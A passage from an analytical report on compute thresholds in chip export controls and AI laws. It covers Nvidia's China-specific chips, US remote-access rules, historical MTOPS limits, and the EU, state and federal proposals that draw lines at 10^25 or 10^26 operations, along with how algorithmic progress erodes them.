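| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | no | yes |
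| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | no | no |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | about 64 | 7.7 | no | no (gaming card) |

The H20 is this report's most precise example of a product designed to stay just under a threshold. It is a version of the H100 with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, where the notification band starts, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would also have put it in that band, so exporting it did not even require a notification. The test of link bandwidth had been dropped, so Nvidia could give the chip the full 900 GB/s. Bloomberg (2023) reported that Nvidia responded to the new rule with three new designs for China, which TweakTown names as the H20, L20 and L2.

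The RTX 4090D is a gaming card for China, about 11 per cent slower than the ordinary RTX 4090. The 2023 rule covered the ordinary card because its TPP is about 5,285. The 4090D has a density of 7.7, so it would have needed a licence if it were a data-centre chip. HotHardware's *US Issues Apparent Warning To NVIDIA Over Redesigned Chip Shipments To China* reported rumours of the card in December 2023, and Nvidia announced it before the end of the month. Its successor for China, the RTX 5090D of early 2025, has a TPP of about 4,750.

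### "The very next day"

On 2 December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned at a defence forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would "control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). Nvidia replied in a statement to Tom's Hardware that it was following "the government's clear guidelines" (*US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*, 2023).

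Raimondo was trying to keep a capability out of China, and a chip at 2,368 is hardly less capable than one at 2,400. But the government had published a number, and Nvidia had designed a product that complied with it. If officials will restrict whatever comes just under the threshold, companies can no longer rely on it to know what they may sell, and it has become, in Schauer's terms, a rule of thumb.

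The H20 went on sale in China in 2024, but the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025, sixteen months after the warning of next-day action and under a different president. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. The new requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed.

Neither rule had covered memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. The H20 does only about 15 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100, so it is poorly suited to training. But to generate each new token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and when it serves few users at a time, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads its memory at about 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100, so it can be faster at this work. In 2023 officials had been thinking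 mainly about training. The omission mattered much more by early 2025, when developers were selling models that generated long chains of reasoning before each answer.

### The rules up to December 2026

In the summer of 2025 the government agreed to license the H20 again. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy further. Chips above the 2023 limits still need a licence for export to China, but if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, officials now decide each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

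The rule gives two examples of qualifying chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a per cent under the limit. This time the chip existed before the limit, and officials appear to have set the limit to include it.

The conditions make it much harder to design a new chip that falls just within the limit. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so a new model made only for China does not qualify. The exporter must explain any change in specifications since launch, and can ship no more than half as many units to China and Macau as it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.

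Buyers could also get around all these limits by leaving the chips in another country and using them over the internet. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed this out, and in 2023 the bureau replied that it shared the concern and asked for suggestions. The 2023 rule required a licence for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that belonged to someone else.

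The Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of that gap with a rule in November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies getting round the limits through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

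This threshold applies to a group of chips, whereas the earlier ones applied to each chip separately. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is fairly typical, these would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 total about 32 million TPP, well over the threshold.

The rule counts data centres that share work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's chips over several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster nevertheless advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest. The rule also restored licence requirements for a wider group of countries, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removed most of a January 2025 worldwide licensing scheme that the government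 had never enforced. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the 12,000,000 figure may change.

### A measure that went stale

The United States had previously limited computer exports by speed, and had to keep changing the limit. In the 1990s it measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, explains that a higher figure meant greater theoretical speed but did not show how a machine would perform on a particular task.

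Ordinary computers soon caught up with the limits. Under a law for the 1998 fiscal year, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries that included China, India and Russia. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple advertised it as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon. The notification level rose to 6,500 in January 2000. The level above which exporters needed a licence was 28,000 by the end of that year and later rose to 85,000. In January 2002 the president raised it to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the official justification for the last increase focused on how widely available such computers were, and called for a more thorough analysis.

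A bigger problem by then was that the system controlled individual machines, which is why GAO's *Export Controls*, from December 2000, called it "ineffective". A country could buy many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, and link them to exceed the limit. The link test of 2022, the density test of 2023 and the data-centre total of 2026 address the same concern.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* reports the president's view that the new formula was more accurate and easier to calculate. The formula gave more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers. According to GAO, this was meant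 to separate those machines from ones that anyone could buy. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, and officials have since raised that repeatedly too.

The TPP limit of 4,800 has lasted longer without changing, even though the RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded it within a week of the October 2022 rule. MTOPS limits were supposed to cover only exceptional computers, so they had to rise as ordinary ones improved. The chip limits are supposed to hold China at a fixed level while everyone else moves ahead, so leaving the number unchanged serves that purpose better each year. They work only if China can't get equivalent chips elsewhere. If Chinese factories could make plenty of chips above 4,800, the limit would mostly cost American companies sales, and the foreign-availability argument that repeatedly led to higher MTOPS limits would apply again.

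### How fast the rule-maker could answer

The naval powers negotiated cruiser limits in 1922, 1930 and 1936, and any change needed the agreement of the countries it would restrict. By the time they agreed on a response to Japan's Mogami-class cruisers, Japan had left the talks. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can change its chip rules without agreement from Nvidia or China. It issued the rules first and took comments afterwards. When companies asked for more time to prepare, it replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips.

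A chip maker can also respond to a limit much faster than a shipyard can. Mogami took nearly four years from laying the keel to entering service, while Nvidia could make an A800 by slowing the links on a chip it was already producing. The bureau took about a year to restrict the A800, which is quick for a government, and Chinese companies used that year to buy chips. In November 2023 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said it had enough chips, mainly H800s, to develop its AI model for at least a couple more generations.

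Moving quickly also depends on staff, and Raimondo used the same speech to ask for more money for export controls. Politics can also slow a government down. The US government waited sixteen months to restrict the H20, then reversed the decision within about three months.

### Who did the measuring

The naval treaties had no inspectors. Each government reported the tonnage and guns of its own ships, and a navy that understated a ship's weight could build a better ship within its allowance. Other governments usually found out by luck. In 1936 the Italian Zara-class cruiser Gorizia went into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and the British worked out that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit but did nothing about it. Guns were easier to check, since anyone near the ship could count the barrels and estimate their size. Japan kept to the 6.1-inch limit while it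 was bound by the treaty.

Chip makers also report their own figures, but they have less reason to understate them. Nvidia advertises its chips by speed, and customers can test the chips they buy. The bureau now also requires laboratory tests, which provide a check independent of the seller.

The data-centre limit of November 2026 is much harder to verify. Testing a chip does not reveal who is renting it, or whether the customer's parent company is Chinese. The operator has to know its customers and add up what each of them uses, and the exporter needs a licence only if it knows what the chips are for. The bureau is therefore closer to the position of the naval powers, which depended on what others chose to tell them.

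### Could the buyer undo the limit?

Japan owned its cruisers and shipyards and had designed the ships to take larger guns, so it could fit them as soon as the treaties lapsed. A Chinese company that buys an H20 has neither the chip's design nor the factory that made it. If the maker permanently disables circuits in the chip, the buyer has no practical way to turn them back on, and there is no well-documented case of anyone doing so with an A800, H800 or H20.

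A limit in software is less secure. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, to discourage miners from buying up the supply. Within weeks it mistakenly released a driver that removed the restriction.

Buyers can also change the parts around the chip. Workshops in China have moved the processors from RTX 4090 and 4090D cards onto new boards with cooling suited to servers and 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. The exemption for gaming chips depends on how the maker designs and markets them, so it does not account for what a workshop does after the sale.

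## Which compute lines have AI laws drawn, and who can move them?

AI laws set their compute threshold at either 10^25 FLOP, as in the European Union, or 10^26, as in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. The US Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but members have proposed 10^26 and the AI developer Anthropic has proposed 10^25. Most of the American laws and proposals also set a threshold for how much money a developer earns or spends.

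The rules for changing compute thresholds differ more than the thresholds themselves. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, a bill in Congress would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it, and California's officials can only recommend a change.

### The lines in December 2026

The money figures below are annual unless the table gives another period.

| Law or proposal | Compute line | What counts | Money test | Main duties | Who can change the line |
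|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | more than 10^25, as a presumption | all training, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | none | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | the Commission, up or down, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 or more, plus two other conditions | cumulative training compute | none | assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | the government, by decree |
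| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | more than 10^26 | original run and later modifications | over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | publish a report on each model, report incidents; larger developers also publish a safety framework | the legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | more than 10^26 | broadly as in California | revenue test for the heavier duties | broadly as in California, with faster incident reports | the legislature |
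| Illinois's SB 315 (enacted 2026) | more than 10^26 | broadly as in California | revenue test for the heavier duties | as in New York, plus independent audits | the legislature |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | more than 10^26 | broadly as in California | over $50 million revenue for any duty | as in California, plus licensed auditors | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | more than 10^26 | original run and later modifications | none for the basic duties; two higher tiers | reports for all; framework, audits and registration for larger developers | a Commerce Department official, upwards only |
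| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | more than 10^25 | training compute | over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending | independent safety tests; the government could block a model | Congress, for anything stricter |

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials would find that hard to judge for every new release, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

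A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will cross it. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on factors such as its test results and number of business users. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power with the US bills, which mostly rely on a high compute figure and a cost or revenue threshold.

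Under the Uniform Machine Gun Act, pistol shells near a gun also created a presumption of aggressive purpose, which the gun's owner then had to disprove. Both laws use a fact that is easy to check in place of one that is hard to prove, and that fact shifts the burden of argument without settling the case. Unlike Schauer's rigid driving age, a presumption allows mistakes in both directions to be corrected, but it leaves developers less certain of their legal position.

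The presumption also matches the test less well over time, because the standard for "most advanced" rises as developers build better models, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. A model just above 10^25 was close to the best in the world in 2023. By late 2026, such a model could be well behind the leaders, and its developer would still have to rebut a presumption that it matched them.

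### Three states and South Korea

The US figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies it to "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Any developer that trains one with more compute than that must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

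The revenue test was added to the bill after it was introduced. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recommended a test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". According to a later committee analysis, the bill's supporters then answered its opponents by raising the test to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation.

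New York and Illinois followed California closely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states have enacted their laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and apply a revenue test only to the larger developers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the other two states allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires the independent audits that California dropped.

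South Korea also draws the line at 10^26, but its AI Basic Act leaves the figure to a presidential decree. The decree covers a system only if it also uses the most advanced techniques and poses a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. The government promised companies at least a year without fines after the act took effect on 22 January 2026.

### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined most of the state rules with licensed auditors and would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws impose their basic duties even on companies with no revenue. An investor-funded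 company with revenue below that threshold could therefore have trained a model of any size without having any duties under the draft.

The same two members corrected this in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees. The bill has three tiers:

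- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly independent audit.
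- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. It must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months.

In June, Anthropic published its own framework, which called for mandatory independent tests and government authority to block dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). The rules would cover a model only if training it took more than 10^25 operations and its developer either had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation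 of the framework's ideas into legislative language and promised revisions (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The money tests can give different results for the same company. A company with no product could spend $400 million of its investors' money on AI each year and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The June draft would not have applied to it. California's law and the FRONTIER Act would impose their basic duties on it. The FRONTIER Act would not treat it as a large developer, because a large developer must meet both a spending test and a revenue test. The company would meet the first, having spent $1.2 billion over three years, but not the second. Anthropic's proposal would not cover it, because the company has no revenue and $400 million a year is below the proposal's research figure.

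Anthropic's proposal would cover a company with $600 million in AI revenue whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The European presumption would also cover it if the company sold the model in Europe. None of the laws or bills with a 10^26 threshold would cover it.

### What counts toward the total

A compute threshold needs a rule for which training counts toward it. The FRONTIER Act counts "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rule similarly. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task. Without this rule, a developer could stop the main run at 9 × 10^25, do another 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement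 learning and claim to be below the line.

The wording of the bill suggests that its drafters expected companies to design to the line:

- It counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot escape by training in whole-number arithmetic.
- It adds a company's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates, which prevents a developer from dividing itself into small firms.
- It counts spending however the company's accountants record it.
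- It covers a developer that has only begun a training run.

Each operation counts the same regardless of the bit length of the numbers, unlike in the TPP measure for chips, which multiplies by bit length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can train faster and more cheaply, but its total number of operations stays the same.

#### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies build on a model that another developer has released for anyone to download. The original developer may have used nearly all the compute, and the second company very little.

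Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third is roughly 1.3 × 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk.

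The FRONTIER Act has no such fraction. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22, less than a ten-thousandth as much. The bill's total includes the original run, so the resulting model appears to exceed 10^26. It is less clear whether the startup has "trained" that model and so become a frontier developer. The text refers simply to "a preceding foundation model", though one could read the rule as covering only a company that modifies its own earlier model.

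The bill requires the official in charge to define "substantial modification" within 180 days. The term mainly determines when a developer must publish a new report, so the definition may not answer the startup's question. A fraction like the Commission's would, but it would also give companies a new number to stay under.

#### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's capability with a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. Synthetic data is the broader term for training material that a model has generated.

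The EU act's introductory text names synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward 10^25. The amount is fairly easy to estimate. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, not the six needed for training. Suppose a teacher that uses a trillion parameters for each token writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on those and another four trillion:

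teacher's writing: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

student's training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 2.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European line. The teacher used more than two-thirds of that to generate the data. Training the teacher might have taken 10^26 or more. Adding that would put the student over either line, but the introductory text mentions only the compute used to generate the data.

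The American wording is narrower. A student is usually a new model, not a modification of the teacher, so the compute used to train the teacher does not seem to count under the FRONTIER Act, and it is doubtful whether the compute the teacher uses to write text for the student does. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act's definitions close to California's, which have no distillation rule.

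### Who can move the number

Under Article 51, the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and can raise or lower it. It does this through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. Despite calls to use this power, the Commission had not changed the threshold by December 2026. South Korea's government can change its threshold by amending the decree, without a vote in the legislature.

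American lawmakers have given officials less freedom. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can act on the advice. The June federal draft similarly called for yearly recommendations from the director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, starting by January 2028. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a stricter arrangement in a September 2025 bill. The energy secretary could propose a replacement for that bill's 10^26 line, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which is nearly as hard as passing a new law.

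#### A line that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise the compute line and the money figures, but not lower them. The under secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years, decide whether to raise them and publish the reasons.

This fits awkwardly with the standard the official must apply. The bill says each figure should be set to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. It lists "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" as one consideration. Better hardware makes large training runs cheaper and more common, which could be a reason to raise the line, but better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that, for this reason, definitions based on compute may not last. If dangerous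 abilities appeared in models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the under secretary could report on them but would need Congress to change the law.

Schauer observed that officials find it easier to excuse someone whom a rule should not have caught than to reach someone it missed. The bill makes this asymmetry a legal requirement, since officials can raise its compute line but not lower it. Its drafters may have wanted to give small companies some assurance that a later official will not bring them under the law.

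Lawmakers may also have expected compute lines to become outdated, like the old MTOPS limits on computer exports, which officials had to keep raising. But those limits measured computer speed, which was what the government wanted to control. Training compute is only a proxy for a model's abilities, and the relationship between the two can change.

#### The limits of administrative law

Even an increase would probably take about a year. The bill requires the under secretary to follow the general federal rulemaking procedure in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, which normally means publishing a proposal, letting the public comment and explaining the final decision. The new figure could not apply until at least 180 days after that.

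A company or campaign group could then challenge the decision in court. Judges can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant evidence and connect it to its decision. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better. It must give a fuller explanation if people have relied on the earlier position.

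Since the *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024, judges also decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If the under secretary issued a rule on whether the startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model is a frontier developer, a court could therefore disagree. The decision would matter less for the compute threshold itself, because the bill expressly lets the under secretary choose the number. A court would mainly ask whether the under secretary had stayed within the power to increase the threshold and had given adequate reasons.

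ATF had no comparable power over the definition of a machine gun, and it lost in court after reinterpreting the wording to cover bump stocks. A power to change the threshold avoids that problem only when an official wants to raise the figure. An official who wanted to reach models below 10^26 would lack that power, as ATF did, and would have even less room to reinterpret the law, because a number leaves little to interpret.

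The Bureau of Industry and Security could change its chip limits quickly, in part because the export-control statute exempts it from most of these procedures. Companies also have much less chance to challenge the bureau's rules in court. The FRONTIER Act contains no such exemption for its thresholds. The bureau responds to foreign buyers and the chips made for them, and Congress has usually given agencies more freedom in such matters than in regulating American companies at home.

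A federal law could also stop the states from moving their own lines. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, except on protected subjects such as child safety. Hashim calls the Anthropic draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could make the rules stricter. Today a state that thought 10^26 too high could choose a lower figure, and other states could see how it worked.

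### How many models are above each line?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of training runs, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations by June 2025. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023. Developers added about two a month during 2024. Even if that pace did not increase, the total would have passed 60 by December 2026.

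Far fewer models were above 10^26 in mid-2025. The clearest case was Grok 3, which xAI released that February. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at roughly 4 × 10^26. The exact count is uncertain because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. Outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the run or the model's performance, so their estimate for a model near a threshold can fall on either side of it. A regulator can require the developer's own records, so the official list may differ from every public one.

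The number of companies covered matters more for the cost of a law. Huxiu, a Chinese business publication, estimates in *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) that five companies meet both of Anthropic's tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon may be missing from that list, since both train their own models and easily pass the money test, but that depends on the size of their largest runs. Even a fuller list would be much shorter than one of every developer with a model above 10^25.

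### Would a line at 10^25 reach startups?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the lower figure soon after Anthropic's draft leaked. In a post of 17 October 2026, reproduced in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he argued that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about a hundred times the threshold. Large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, which would help the companies already ahead.

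Sacks is right that a startup can afford to cross 10^25. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its full 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 would cost about $140 million, and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, but many startups have raised more than enough for a 10^25 run. Epoch AI estimates that the French startup Mistral crossed that line in July 2024 with Mistral Large 2, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

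A startup that only fine-tunes other companies' models might cross it too. If the original training run counts, as it seems to under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a line at 10^25 would cover every company building on a downloaded model as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

The money test deals with all this, because a company that spends $14 million on a training run, or even ten times that, is nowhere near $1 billion a year in research spending. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, had told WIRED before Sacks's October post that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED thought that a handful of promising startups might meet it, since competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars, but these would be young companies that already spend heavily.

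The money test considerably weakens Sacks's objection to Anthropic's proposal. The European line has no such test, so a small developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, or take on the duties.

Sacks's word "eventually" is also partly justified. As computing gets cheaper, almost any serious developer will be able to pass the 10^25 compute line. The money figures would then decide who is covered, but inflation and the industry's growth will bring more companies above those too. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting the under secretary raise both the compute line and the money figures.

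With a money test in place, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 operations mostly affects which of a large company's models the law covers. At 10^26, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could release a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without the law covering it. At 10^25, the same company would have to submit that model for testing, while a startup with an identical model would not. This difference is hard to justify if the danger comes only from the model, but it makes more sense if the aim is to put the cost of testing on companies that can pay for it, or if a large company's models reach many more people.

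## Can developers get frontier capability below a compute line?

Developers can reach frontier capability below a compute line, but only after a delay. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, so later models can match one that originally needed more than 10^26 operations while using far less. This happens even if developers ignore the law. It differs from deliberately choosing a training method to keep total compute under a legal limit, much as Nvidia slowed the links on its chips.

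There is strong evidence that developers can get more capability below a fixed compute line over time, although how fast this happens is uncertain. There is much less evidence that developers deliberately design their models to stay below a line. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several methods that would work, but it calls them potential loopholes and names no developer that has used one to avoid a law.

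### The same ability for less compute

Researchers usually call the yearly fall "algorithmic progress". Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute a model needed to predict text equally well. The amount halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold fall each year. At that rate, the time for a tenfold fall is:

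log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If a model needed 10^26 operations to train in January 2026, a developer could train an equally capable one with about 3.3 × 10^25 in January 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 in January 2028. These later models would fall below the American lines from the start and below the European line of 10^25 from about February 2028.

Several other estimates are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists two, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But two recent reviews of the evidence give much higher rates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year once the later stages of training are included. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned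 with the dangers of AI, finds 16-fold or 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data are averaged, and forecasts 20-fold for the following year.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Same, across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | 2.1 years | 7 months to 6 years |
| Epoch AI | about 10× | 1 year | 7 months to 3.3 years |
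| MIRI | about 20× | 9 months | 5 months to 3.3 years |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Most leading developers don't publish their training compute, and models soon get nearly full marks on any test, so no single test can be used to compare models over long periods. Epoch AI gives an example of how so few data points can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for that performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

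MIRI's figure measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that an earlier model has already reached. This is more useful to a legislature, which wants to know how soon other developers can reproduce a model that regulators thought worth examining. But some of this progress depends on the earlier models. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, the usual estimates include only the small model's compute.

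Better data may explain more of the fall in compute needed than better algorithms do. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined each year's public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets and trained models on the combinations. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. The largest runs used only 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European line, and the gains may be larger at full size. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern design's advantage over an older one grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as compute rose 30-fold.

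Some strong models are already under the European line. A comment on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that two Chinese models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. The formula of six operations per parameter per token gives nearly the same answer. R1-0528 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek was short of chips, so it had strong reason to economise on compute regardless of the European line.

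### A break in OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published data that may show drift speeding up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training, so lower is better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. On their scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

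Loss falls both when a developer uses more compute and when its methods improve. The fitted lines do not separate the two, so they do not show that algorithmic progress became seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pre-training runs larger, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and a series of bigger runs took effect at almost the same time. The measurements may also be flawed, because the unseen text was a small sample from OpenAI's own code.

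Still, the threefold figure uses data that end in 2023, so it is probably too low for 2026 if better methods account for even a modest part of the change.

### Methods that would keep a model under the line

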